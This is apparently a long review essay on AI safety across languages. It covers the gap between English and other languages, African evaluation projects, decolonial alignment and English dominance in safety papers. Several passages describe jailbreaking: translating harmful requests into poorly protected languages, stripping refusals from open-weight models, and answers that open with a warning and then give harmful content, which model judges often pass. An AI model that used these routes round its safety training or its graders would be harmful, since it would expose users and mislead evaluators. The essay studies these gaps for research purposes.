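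However, these gains are uneven. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) passed texts through chains of African and South American languages. The model Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4, and the next best scored 43.7. In *HealMed* (2026), a set of medical tests, commercial models averaged 79 to 84 per cent in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, but no open-source or specialised medical model scored above 60. A clinic that depends on a free model may wait much longer for the gap to close.

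Better models do not always have a smaller gap between English and other languages. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) compared how well models understood evidence in English and in other languages. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest English score, 0.489, but also the largest average loss, 0.101. Across all the models, the loss grew from 0.063 in the second-best-supported of Joshi and colleagues' six language classes to 0.104 in the least supported. Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that scale narrows the gap among open-weight models, which anyone can download. The gap was 4.7 points for the large version of Llama 3.1 and 12.3 for the small version, but in the Apertus family the larger model had a slightly wider gap.

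Even fluent models can lack local knowledge. The commercial models tested in *INCLUDE-2.0* scored 14.5 points lower on facts recorded mainly in local sources than on widely documented facts about the same regions. A chatbot could write excellent Hausa and still not recognise a fraud well known in Kano.

A deeper problem for the self-correction argument is that understanding a language and refusing harmful requests in it are different abilities. Ren and colleagues tested whether safety improves along with general capability. They combined each of 26 chat models' scores on a dozen ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score, then calculated the rank correlation between capability and performance on various safety benchmarks. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability, but resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training,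 did not. On three sets of jailbreaks the correlations ran from −28 to −43 per cent, so the more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak.

Translating a harmful request into a poorly protected language is a kind of jailbreak. If it follows the same pattern, improving models' language skills could make the problem worse until safeguards catch up. Defenders of self-correction can reply that these models date from 2024 or earlier, and that safety training may transfer more fully in models that represent many languages in similar ways, which tests of transfer can check directly.

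The improvement so far may also have depended on special effort. Burkert and colleagues note that every major laboratory gives the ten best-supported languages in their study dedicated training and evaluation, and Cohere's laboratory built Aya specifically to cover more languages. To separate the effect of this work from general progress, researchers would need to know which languages each developer had deliberately worked on. If the other languages improved just as fast, and their refusal rates rose towards the English level with each release, waiting would look reasonable. If translation kept improving but refusal rates still lagged behind English, the argument for waiting would fail as far as safety is concerned.

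The case for a common language would weaken if models became safe in every language. Models that understood every language well enough to be safe in it could probably translate research well too, so a Hausa-speaking researcher would have less reason to write her papers in English.

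## The case for independent safety research in other languages

In July 2025, researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in an international test of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They wrote ten fraud tasks, translated the test into Swahili and judged how safely the agents behaved. Usman and Oladimeji want much more participation of this kind. Other researchers think participation isn't enough, because whoever defines the harms, chooses the models and owns the tools still decides what counts as safe, however many languages a test covers. In the July test, Singapore's institute ran the fraud tests on its own platform, wrote the scoring guides and led the analysis. These researchers want other language communities to build and control their own safety research.

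### Who controls an evaluation

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed version of the argument in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* They call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their resources. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep working after a single project ends.

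To compare projects, they look at four dimensions, which they shorten to PAAI:

- **Power** has two parts. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, money and access to models.
- **Access** covers the terms on which evaluators get these resources, such as how long they last and whether a provider can withdraw them.
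- **Adequacy** covers the rigour of the evaluation and its fit with the place it is meant to inform.
- **Independence** is the evaluators' freedom to choose targets, publish and continue without anyone's approval.

Within design authority, they also separate setting the rules from contributing tasks or translations under someone else's rules. Kenya did the second.

They then sort projects by who held each part of power. In "extractive collaboration", outsiders control the infrastructure and most or all of the design. In "dependent innovation", local researchers design the evaluation but can't run or sustain it without resources that others control. In "constrained independence", local researchers design the evaluation and control at least some of the infrastructure, but lack the means to expand. A fourth arrangement, running tests that others designed, appeared only among members of the joint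 government tests. Three researchers separately classified twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025 and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Project | Design | Infrastructure | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Extractive collaboration* | | | |
| Joint multilingual safety test (Kenya) | External | External | None |
| Joint agent test (Kenya) | Partly Kenyan | External | Minimal |
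| Georgia Tech audit of medical models | External | External | Not assessed |
| Barcelona fetal ultrasound study | External | External | Not assessed |
| *Dependent innovation* | | | |
| Uhura (science and truthfulness) | African-led | External | Partial |
| AfroBench (general ability) | African-led | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench (general ability) | African-led | External | Partial |
| Qhala's critique of a medical benchmark | African-led | None used | For the critique only |
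| Rwandan review of AI in universities | African-led | None used | For the analysis only |
| *Constrained independence* | | | |
| Lelapa AI's InkubaLM (language model) | African-led | Partly African | Partial |
| Sunbird AI (speech recognition) | African-led | African-led | High |
| SAfriSenti (sentiment in tweets) | African-led | African-led | High |

Evaluators who controlled only the design of their tests were never rated more than partially independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run tests as part of independence. The ratings also depend on how they classify outside support. They treat a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, but free computing credits as only partly the evaluator's or not at all, because the company that provides them can take them away. Sunbird's high rating therefore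 depends on a grant from the Hewlett Foundation.

Both highly rated projects tested speech recognition or sentiment analysis, using models the teams could run themselves. None of the three safety projects was more than partially independent. The best of them, Uhura, used free credits from OpenAI to test OpenAI's models, and several of its authors worked there. The table is good evidence that African teams can run evaluations independently, but it contains no example of a team independently testing the safety of a leading commercial model.

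### Whether Kenya's part was extractive

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the report on the agent test, confirms the facts behind the classification. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. France and Korea ran their own variations, but the report mentions no run by Kenya. Kenya's tasks made up only ten of the 156 in each language.

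Other details fit the label less well. Every language received the same set of tasks, so the agents presumably faced the Kenyan fraud scenarios in French and Japanese too. The institutes defined safe behaviour together. The Kenyan team also wrote the Kiswahili chapter and drew its own conclusions. It criticised the stronger agent for sharing patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them, and it asked for closer attention to regional privacy norms.

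*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier joint test in which Kenya had a smaller role. Kenyan staff marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. The prompts came from the industry consortium MLCommons, the American company Meta and a Japanese research institute, and none came from an African source. But the two models tested, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, were open-weight, and the organisers put the datasets and scoring metrics in a public toolkit, so anyone with enough computing power could rerun much of the test without asking permission. Adan and colleagues say the records show no Kenyan right to repeat it, which makes Kenya sound more dependent than it was. Their point is stronger for the agent test, because its report identifies the models only by letters and an outsider can't tell which ones to test again.

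The comparison with Canada also complicates the label. Canada translated prompts, marked answers and wrote up results for Cantonese and Farsi but, like Kenya, it has no recorded model run in any of the joint tests. Adan and colleagues infer that national income can't fully explain who runs the models, but add that the documents don't show whether either country chose its role. The Kenyan government was proud to join. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* calls membership "a historic step" and notes that Kenya is the network's only African member.

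"Extractive" therefore works as a technical term for a division of authority, but in ordinary English it suggests that someone took something from Kenya unfairly, which the records don't show. The division still matters because the automated judges disagreed with human markers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Kenyans who could spot such errors had no control over the judges.

Adan and colleagues propose changes to joint tests. Each participant would lead the work on at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and would receive models and computing power directly. Access would last several years on written terms. Organisers would check the automated judges in every language, and participants could publish separately and reuse what they had helped to build. By this standard, Kenya's role in the agent test partly met the conditions on design, adequacy and independence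 but failed the one on infrastructure. The public record did not include the terms of access.

### The African agenda

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, want to build institutions as well as reform joint tests. They cite an index in which only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The data end in November 2023, so they miss later work. The plan has five points:

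1. Base AI policy on human rights, with legal safeguards and a say for the communities affected.
2. Found an African AI Safety Institute to test locally developed models, study regional risks and obtain the computing power to evaluate frontier models.
3. Teach the public about AI through school curricula, media campaigns and jargon-free courses in many languages.
4. Build an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with benchmarks for more than 25 African languages.
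5. Hold an annual African Union forum with a mandate of at least ten years, which would report on incidents and negotiate jointly with technology companies.

The language benchmarks would mainly measure how well the warning system works, for example at spotting inflammatory posts in Kiswahili or Oromo, rather than whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests. Researchers have since started studying refusals without waiting for a continental institute. *AfriGuard* (2026), which is about refusal in African languages, cites two other safety benchmarks from the same year, UbuntuGuard and TukaBench.

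Reaching 25 languages will still be hard. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) says that every African language missing from FLORES-200, a standard set of translated test sentences, needs "foundational support" first. Someone also has to choose which 25 to include. Segun and colleagues warn that companies that favour commercially valuable languages could create a new hierarchy among African languages, and a public programme with a fixed number of places could do the same.

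### Model risks and deployment risks

Liz Orembo, a policy researcher in the same movement, explains why translating existing safety tests wouldn't be enough. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) distinguishes model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which arise when institutions use it. Model risks include deception and help with biological weapons. Deployment risks include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, welfare decisions that nobody can appeal, and medical translation in a language nobody tested. A model could pass every frontier safety test in one country and still cause harm in another because their institutions differ.

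Orembo argues that many safety measures depend on working courts, regulators and newspapers. A transparency report is much less useful where no one can act on what it reveals. She concludes that Africa needs institutions that produce their own evidence, as well as a seat in existing ones. Since Africa's 54 countries are unlikely to each manage a sophisticated institute, she proposes a regional one through the African Union. It would involve civil society groups, which often encounter AI harms before they appear in official reports.

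Many of Orembo's examples have little to do with language. A welfare system without appeals would be just as unfair in English, and a right of appeal would probably help more than a testing institute. Severe risks also concern countries that don't build the models. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, argue that tests designed in the West can miss African pathways to severe harm. Two of them, Stephanie Kasaon and Michael Michie, also worked on both joint tests for Kenya, so taking part in other people's evaluations hasn't stopped them from developing their own agenda.

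### Decolonial alignment

In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023), IBM researcher Kush Varshney applies a similar argument to alignment, the work of making a model behave according to chosen values. Varshney starts from coloniality, meaning forms of domination that outlast colonial rule, including control over what counts as knowledge, and sees it in three current practices. Companies keep their models closed, so communities can't retrain them. They treat values drawn from Western philosophy as universal. They also accept values only as explicit instructions, although many traditions teach morality through stories, ritual or art.

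The alternative draws on a Hindu distinction between duties common to everyone, such as telling the truth, and duties that depend on a person's situation. A doctor may accept the general duty and still lie to spare a patient a shock. In practice, the proposal would change five things:

- Developers would release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.
- Communities would train small add-ons, called adapters, to express their own values.
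- A public library would hold the adapters for others to use and revise.
- A controller program would choose among them according to the situation.
- Researchers would look for ways to derive values from stories, music and other forms besides written rules.

Adapters matter because they lower the cost of retraining a model. Ordinary retraining may change every number in a weight matrix W. Low-rank adaptation, the method Varshney favours, leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, giving W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or one for every 256 in W. Retraining a released model has already proved useful to Jacaranda Health, which trained Meta's Llama 2 further on Kiswahili text for a maternal health service in East Africa.

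The proposal would move the last stage of training to local communities, but large companies would still build the underlying models. It also wouldn't provide a way to check the results. Varshney admits that no benchmarks exist for context-specific harms, and the controller had not been tested with language models when he wrote.

Open weights have a more serious drawback, since anyone who can add a community's values to a model can also remove its refusals. Varshney cites a version of Llama 2 that someone had "uncensored" in this way. He responds to the worry that models with few controls are dangerous by saying that others have judged the added risk negligible, and that rejecting such paternalism is part of decoloniality. But that judgement dates from 2023, when models were much weaker, and rejecting paternalism doesn't protect people in other countries from attacks that use an uncensored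 model.

### Objections and replies

Separate programmes can duplicate each other's work and make results harder to compare. If researchers in Nairobi and Lagos define fraud differently, nobody can easily tell whether a model is safer in Kiswahili or in Hausa. Sharing data reduces duplication, and AfroBench did this by combining 22 datasets covering 64 languages. A regional institute would also help, but its working language would probably be English or French, so its Hausa-speaking staff might still face some of the current barriers.

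Money is another difficulty. All twelve projects in the table depended on temporary resources, and IrokoBench drew on five separate sources. Segun and colleagues say that Africa hosts less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers, which makes it hard to run complex automated tests. But useful work can be done with little money or computing power. Sunbird's study took about 20 hours on high-end processors, and SAfriSenti had no outside funding, though it relied on volunteers. The Barcelona study, in which African hospitals supplied only scans, ran on one ordinary graphics card. Permanent staff are often harder to fund than a single experiment, but even a small local team is useful if it can check a model after every update.

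Local institutions may also depend on the companies they are supposed to assess. The Global Center on AI Governance, whose researchers led the African agenda, lists Google and Meta beside projects in its annual report. The listing doesn't show that either company influenced the center's findings, but doing an evaluation in Africa doesn't by itself make it independent of the industry.

Access to frontier models is a harder problem. Developers decide who may test a model before release, and Orembo notes that even the established institutes rely on voluntary arrangements. None of the African projects documents such access. Testers need to find dangerous capabilities before release, even if, as advocates can argue, deployment risks mostly appear afterwards. The African Union could bargain for access on behalf of all its members, but that would take years. For now, an African institute's best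 route to early access is probably through the international network, so its independence would depend partly on being included in that network.

The most troubling objection is that a government could use local control to define criticism as harm. Segun and colleagues report fears about police use of facial recognition in Uganda, and a Nigerian request for access to Twitter's systems so that officials could delete posts. An early warning system that flags "incendiary narratives" could easily flag opposition speeches. Governments are also taking more direct charge of AI policy. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* reports that in June 2026 Kenya's Cabinet assigned a Cabinet committee to steer national AI strategy. Appeals to local values can also be abused, and Varshney acknowledges that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify anti-Muslim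 laws and vigilantism.

The African agenda puts human rights first partly for this reason, and Orembo wants civil society groups inside the regional institute. Supporters can add that some existing safety institutes are also part of government departments. These are fair replies, but they depend on rules about appointments, publication and appeal that still have to be written. PAAI doesn't settle the matter either, because it leaves out legitimacy and legal protection for auditors, so a well-equipped state institute could score well on infrastructure and design while ignoring the people it was meant to protect.

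### Inclusion or independence

The demand for independence defines success differently from Usman's demand for inclusion. If a developer hired enough Hausa speakers to make its model as safe in Hausa as in English, it would resolve most of her complaint about protection. Advocates of independence would still object that the company had chosen what the model refuses and that no Nigerian body could check the result. A well-funded, independent institute in Nairobi could publish excellent tests, but if every developer ignored them, users would be no safer unless regulators or local buyers acted on the findings.

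Most of these writers want both independence and international cooperation. Orembo calls global coordination necessary, and Segun and colleagues want their institute to carry African priorities into international discussions. They also write in English, so independence from English-speaking institutions needn't mean giving up the language. China has its own frontier developers and a safety literature in Chinese, so it comes closer to independence from both the institutions and the language.

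The practical disagreement is whether a participant can gradually gain authority inside a shared project. Kenya marked answers in February 2025 and wrote tasks in July. Britain has since become the network's coordinator, according to its Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. Adan and colleagues had found no further published joint test by October 2026. If Kenya leads part of the next one, with its own scoring rules and direct access to the models, inclusion will look like a workable route to independence. If it writes another ten tasks for someone else to run, the case for a separate African institute will be much stronger.

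## How far English dominates safety research, and whether the gap is growing

People on all sides of this argument assume that English dominates safety research. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) provide the fullest count behind that assumption in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*. They searched papers from 2020 to 2024 from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for NLP, and found nearly 300 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety". They categorised these by hand and discarded 28 per cent as unrelated to the safety of language models. For each remaining paper, they recorded the topic, the languages studied and whether the paper named them.

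To measure agreement, the team also had pairs of annotators label the same papers, in four separate sets of 20. On whether a paper covered any language besides English, the pairs averaged 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A few papers may be mislabeled, but not enough to change the overall pattern.

The yearly totals add up to 218 papers, of which 169, or 78 per cent, dealt with English alone. English came up nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language, although Chinese has a vast amount of text and its own AI industry. Most other languages appeared in papers that covered many languages at once. Afrikaans, for instance, appeared in a single paper, which covered about 30 languages and so had little room for anything specific to Afrikaans. Yong and colleagues single out two exceptions, a study of disinformation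 in Bulgarian and one of offensive language in Nepali.

English-only papers outnumbered multilingual ones in every branch of safety, most heavily in alignment and jailbreaking. There was almost no work on privacy or policy in other languages. Of 24 leading models with published technical reports, 20 supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and red-teaming in several languages.

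### Papers that never mention English

The linguist Emily Bender has long urged NLP researchers to name the language they study, even when it is English, a practice her colleagues call the Bender rule. Yong and colleagues found that 50.6 per cent of the English-only safety papers broke the rule by never using the word "English". Every paper on another language, or on several, named the languages it studied.

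Readers can usually tell that an experiment with English prompts is about English, so a paper that doesn't name its language rarely misleads them about the experiment itself. It can more easily mislead them about the conclusions. A claim that a defence stops jailbreaks sounds general, and a developer could apply it to a model used in forty languages without noticing that the defence was tested only in English. The omission also makes the field harder to measure, because annotators had to look up the datasets of any paper that named no language. Authors can already list the languages they studied on the submission form, but the answers are private.

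### Whether the gap is widening

Yong and colleagues conclude that the gap between English and other languages is growing. Whether their figures support this depends on how one defines the gap.

| Year | English-only papers | All other papers | Difference | Share of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 18 | 24% |
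| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 83 | 23% |

The difference in the number of papers grew from 5 to 83. This is the right figure for judging how much more researchers are learning about safety in English each year. But the difference would grow as the field expanded even if the proportions stayed the same. If one paper in five always dealt with other languages, the difference would be six papers in a field of ten and sixty in a field of a hundred.

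The share of papers on other languages is a better guide to whether attention is moving towards or away from them. It rose from 14 to 23 per cent, so the figures are no evidence that English is crowding other languages out. They don't show much of a shift towards other languages either. The 2020 figure rests on seven papers, and one more paper on another language would have raised it to 25 per cent. After 2021 the share fell, rose and then barely moved between 2023 and 2024, when English-only papers multiplied by 4.5 and the others by 4.4.

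Yong and colleagues also describe the growth as "disproportionately concentrated" in English-only research. English-only papers made up 77 per cent of the increase between 2020 and 2024, slightly less than their 86 per cent share of papers in 2020. But if growth is measured from 2021, when their share was 73 per cent, it was slightly more concentrated in English-only research than the field had been. There were too few papers in the early years to settle whether the growth was disproportionate.

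### What the count could have missed

Yong and colleagues chose ACL venues because they believed these had the most linguistically diverse work. If they are right, English would be even more dominant at the big machine-learning conferences, where a lot of alignment research appears.

The two keywords may have biased the result in the other direction, by missing safety work on languages other than English. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) decided against keyword searches for *SafetyPrompts*, their review of safety datasets, because obvious search terms return thousands of results and still miss relevant work, such as datasets of toxic conversations, that never uses the word "safety". A researcher studying abusive posts in Hindi might well call the work offensive-language detection. If researchers who work on other languages tend to use that older vocabulary, the count understates their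 work, but nobody seems to have checked whether they do.

The count also covers only accepted papers and stops in 2024. It would leave out a Chinese study published in a Chinese-language journal.

### Research since 2024

Two reviews from 2026 show that work on other languages has kept growing. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 studies published between June 2021 and June 2025 and found a noticeable rise from late 2023. The datasets covered 111 languages. Chinese appeared in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese and Tagalog appeared in one each. About 90 per cent of the datasets included a language from the top class of Joshi and colleagues' six-class scale, and only 8 per cent included one from the bottom class, which contains most of the world's languages.

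These counts are rough. The reviewers say they left out single-language papers because these resembled the others, yet ten of their datasets cover only one language. The counts are probably too low for Chinese and other languages with many studies of their own.

Most of the 43 studies only measured a problem, while 11 proposed a way to make models safer. That may be changing. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, the August 2026 review mentioned earlier, narrowed about 1,500 records to 50 studies, using a language model for part of the screening. It describes 16 safety-training and filtering methods in detail, all from 2025 or 2026, too late for Yong and colleagues to count.

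The new work is spread unevenly across languages. The same review lists five safety benchmarks for Southeast Asia but only three for African languages, and it describes the new methods as poorly tested in African languages. Several of the methods come from Singapore, including two for Singlish, the local variety of English. A wealthy city-state with an active government and good universities can evidently make a lot of progress on safety in its own languages within a couple of years.

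Neither review counted English-only papers over the same period, so they don't show whether the gap has narrowed. English-language safety research has grown quickly too. The simplest way to find out would be to repeat the original count for 2025 and 2026, but nobody appears to have published such a count.

### Counting datasets

Röttger and colleagues reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024 and found that 113 of them, or 78.5 per cent, were only in English. Other researchers, including Krasnodębska and colleagues, often cite this figure. Ten datasets were only in Chinese, and there was one each in Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French. The other 16 combined English with at least one more language. One of those used machine translation to cover 106 languages, while the other 143 datasets in the review covered 31 languages in total.

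The dataset review started with 44 datasets its team already knew, added 51 that people suggested after the team advertised the list on Twitter and Reddit, and found 49 more by following references. This method avoids the problems of a keyword search but probably favours datasets known to English-speaking researchers. Still, it's reassuring that two teams using different methods found almost the same figure for English, 78 per cent of papers and 78.5 per cent of datasets.

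Counting datasets can also overstate how well a language is covered, because a dataset that lists a language adds one to its total regardless of how much it contains in that language. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 21 resources for material in Hausa, Swahili or French and found that claims of multilingual coverage often did not hold for individual languages. No resource had material on self-harm or sexual content originally written in Hausa or Swahili. Swahili has considerably more data than Hausa, so it would be expected to do better if the gap simply followed resources.

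### Where the researchers and the money are

Safety research is more spread out geographically than linguistically. *AI safety*, a set of publication statistics from the Emerging Technology Observatory, covers articles from 2019 to 2024. Authors at American organisations contributed to 21 per cent of them, and authors at Chinese organisations to 12 per cent. Germany had 5 per cent, and Britain and India had 4 per cent each. The true shares are probably a little higher, because some articles lack information about where their authors work. American output grew by 66 per cent, Chinese output by 365 per cent and Indian output, from a much lower base, by 1,481 per cent. No African or Latin American country was in the top ten.

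Heavily cited research is more concentrated, with an American share of 30 per cent and a Chinese share of 16 per cent. An earlier ETO analysis, *Still a drop in the bucket*, listed nine American organisations and Tsinghua University in Beijing as the ten largest producers of safety research. The newer table lists seven American organisations, alongside Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Technical University of Munich. Röttger and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 most prolific producers of safety datasets were American.

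The ETO figures cover only articles in English. They show that a fifth of English-language safety articles have an American author, but not how much safety research people write in Chinese, Spanish or Arabic. The August 2026 review is also limited to English. The literature therefore has decent counts of which languages researchers study, but no counts of which languages they write in.

Fellowships train many newcomers to the field and publish some information about their nationality. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, the call for one of the best-known programmes, offers places in Berkeley, London or online and reports that roughly half of fellows are international. A few programmes run elsewhere. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a three-month course in Cape Town that accepted about 1% of applicants. Its ten fellows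 came from countries including South Africa, Sudan, Brazil and India. The number of rejections suggests that lack of interest isn't what keeps such programmes small.

Funding is also concentrated. Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, according to the funding platform Manifund. Its choices can strongly influence which projects happen, whatever language they concern.

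None of this measures language itself. No published survey seems to have asked safety researchers, fellows or grant recipients about their first or working languages. Nationality is a poor substitute, since an international fellow in Berkeley may be a native English speaker from Australia, and an American fellow may have grown up speaking Vietnamese. A dataset like the one behind *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, which follows the careers of more than 600 people from nine fellowships, would be a good place to start collecting this information.

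### Why English dominates

Safety research may not be unusual within NLP. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 7,906 recent NLP papers, and 6,152 of them, again 78 per cent, studied only English. The comparison is rough because the model worked mainly from titles and abstracts, and it counted a paper as English if the paper named no language but used a well-known English benchmark. Even so, it does not support Yong and colleagues' suggestion that inequality between languages may be worse in safety than in language technology generally. Safety researchers probably focus on English largely because of habits they share with everyone else in NLP.

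A shortage of data is the most obvious cause. It is hard to write a safety benchmark for a language in which models can barely hold a conversation, and hard even to establish how much text exists. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* ranks African languages to identify candidates for future safety benchmarks, but the ranking depends heavily on which program is used to identify a text's language. A shortage of data also can't explain why Chinese gets a tenth of the attention that English does, or why Japanese and German get even less.

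Reviewers' preferences could account for some of that. Barkhordar and colleagues looked for reviews that judged a paper by the language it studied rather than its scientific merit. For example, one reviewer wanted a paper explicitly about Korean to test its method on Japanese as well. The team tested six language models on 529 passages from real reviews, labelled by experts, then ran the best model on 15,645 reviews. It flagged such bias in 14.8 per cent of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, and in 0.4 per cent of reviews of English-only papers. For Chinese, the only non-English language with enough reviews for a stable estimate, the rate was 10.5 per cent.

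Of the 100 biased reviews of papers on a single language other than English, 31 contained unearned praise, typically for choosing a neglected language, and 71 contained unearned criticism (a few contained both). In about two thirds of the criticisms, reviewers demanded that the results generalise to other languages, though the authors had never claimed that they would. Papers that named several languages had a much lower rate of bias, 4.2 per cent. This fits a guess in a footnote by Yong and colleagues that reviewers may prefer multilingual papers to papers on one language, and it may help explain why so many languages appear only in papers that cover many at once.

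Papers that introduced datasets and benchmarks attracted more than three times as much negative bias as papers that introduced models. This is a problem for safety research in other languages, where new benchmarks are a large part of the work. But 85 per cent of reviews of papers on one non-English language showed no bias of this kind, and the study didn't test whether biased reviews led to rejections. Most of the papers in it had been accepted, so if biased reviews do lead to rejections, the true rate of bias is higher than the study found. Even so, reviewers alone are unlikely to have produced a field that is 78 per cent English, since many authors presumably never start studies in languages such as Korean.

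Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022) argue in *Square One Bias in NLP* that NLP researchers have a standard experiment in mind, their "square one", in which they train a familiar kind of model on English data and try to maximise its accuracy. Researchers who want to do something new usually study fairness, efficiency or another language, but seldom two at once. Of 461 papers presented as talks at the ACL's 2021 conference, 69 per cent tested only English, and 6 per cent contributed on more than one of four dimensions (multilinguality, fairness, efficiency and interpretability). Yong and colleagues think that researchers who have already moved from accuracy to safety likewise tend to keep working in English.

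Ruder and colleagues argue that a technique that helps in English may do nothing, or do harm, in a language with different grammar or less data, so working this way can mislead researchers even though it keeps results easy to compare. They also blame conferences, which assign each paper to reviewers from a single specialism, and companies, which have good reason to concentrate on languages that many customers speak.

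A general tendency to stay at square one is more plausible than the claim that safety researchers change only one thing at a time. If they did, safety papers should focus on English noticeably more often than NLP papers as a whole, but the figure is about 78 per cent for both. A fairer test would compare safety papers with other papers on similar tasks, leaving out machine translation, which has to involve more than one language.

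The habit of working with English data starts in introductory courses. In a survey by Ruder and colleagues, 71 teachers of introductory NLP courses in various parts of the world answered questions about their classes. In about two thirds of the classes, most of the students shared a native language other than English, and fewer than a quarter of the teachers were native English speakers. More than three quarters of the teachers still used English data for the first experiment. Training more safety researchers in São Paulo or Nairobi would change who does the research, but they may well go on to test their models in English unless their first exercises are in Portuguese or Swahili.

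## Whether safety training in English protects people who use other languages

Safety training in English gives people who use other languages some protection, but it is uneven. In recent tests with translated prompts, most of the leading commercial models were about as safe in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, but some smaller models that anyone can download were much less safe in low-resource languages. The measured gap also depends on who scores the answers and how they count answers that make no sense.

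### The joint government test

In the joint government test for which Kenya marked the Kiswahili answers, both people and a model judge scored the results, and the human verdict stood when they disagreed. The institutes published a report in 2025 and a paper in January 2026. According to Vij and colleagues, the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and didn't help anyone do harm.

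On average, the markers accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The report doesn't say which model was which. The models usually did slightly worse in other languages, including Mandarin and Japanese as well as Kiswahili, than in English, but the gap was never more than about 10 to 15 per cent. Each national team described its own languages in its own way, so the table can't be used to rank them.

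| Language | Safety compared with English | Answers on which judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Jailbreaks succeeded in 64% of cases against 26% for one model, and 33% against 23% for the other | 18.9% |
| Telugu | More invented or meaningless answers | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | Slightly less safe | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 21 of 496 answers were unacceptable where the English one was acceptable | 8.9% |
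| French | Average gap of about 1 point | 8.3% |
| Korean | Only about half the answers to jailbreaks were acceptable for at least one model | 6.7% |
| Kiswahili | As for Korean, and the two models differed by up to 31 points | 5% or less |
| Cantonese | No significant difference in how often answers were unacceptable | 5% or less |
| Malay | Some answers gave a warning and then partial harmful instructions | 5% or less |

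The models scored lowest on jailbreaks, especially outside English. On privacy, they did worse in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. The overall gap between English and French was small, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks.

Some of the scores are partly based on answers in a different language from the one listed in the table. One model answered half the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42 per cent entirely in Mandarin. A model that refuses in English still withholds the harmful information, but its refusal is weak evidence of how it behaves when it writes Cantonese.

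### How far to trust a model judge

The disagreements between the judge and the human markers could change the results considerably. The Japanese team marked 400 answers from each model to one set of prompts. The judge had passed 40 of the 81 answers they found unacceptable from the first model and 19 of the 30 from the second, and it never failed an answer they found acceptable. Using the judge alone would have given failure rates of about 10 and 3 per cent, compared with 20 and 7.5 per cent from the human markers. If a judge is this lenient in Japanese but accurate in English, a model that fails twice as often in Japanese can look equally safe in both languages.

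Across the languages, disagreements most often arose when an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. The judge often marked these answers as safe because of the warning. Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation, and the judge missed refusals that did not come at the start. The Kenyan team also found that the judge marked some safe Kiswahili answers as unsafe.

These results only partly support Peppin and colleagues' argument that model judges are probably less reliable in languages with little data. Telugu had the second-highest rate of disagreement, but Japanese had the highest and Kiswahili had one of the lowest. Most languages had only a few markers, so some of the variation may reflect how strict those markers were. The markers could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree.

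Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five model judges on five tasks covering 25 languages. They gave the judges correct answers with the same content in each language, so a perfect judge would have accepted all of them. Agreement between languages averaged only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa that can compare more than two sets of verdicts. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved agreement.

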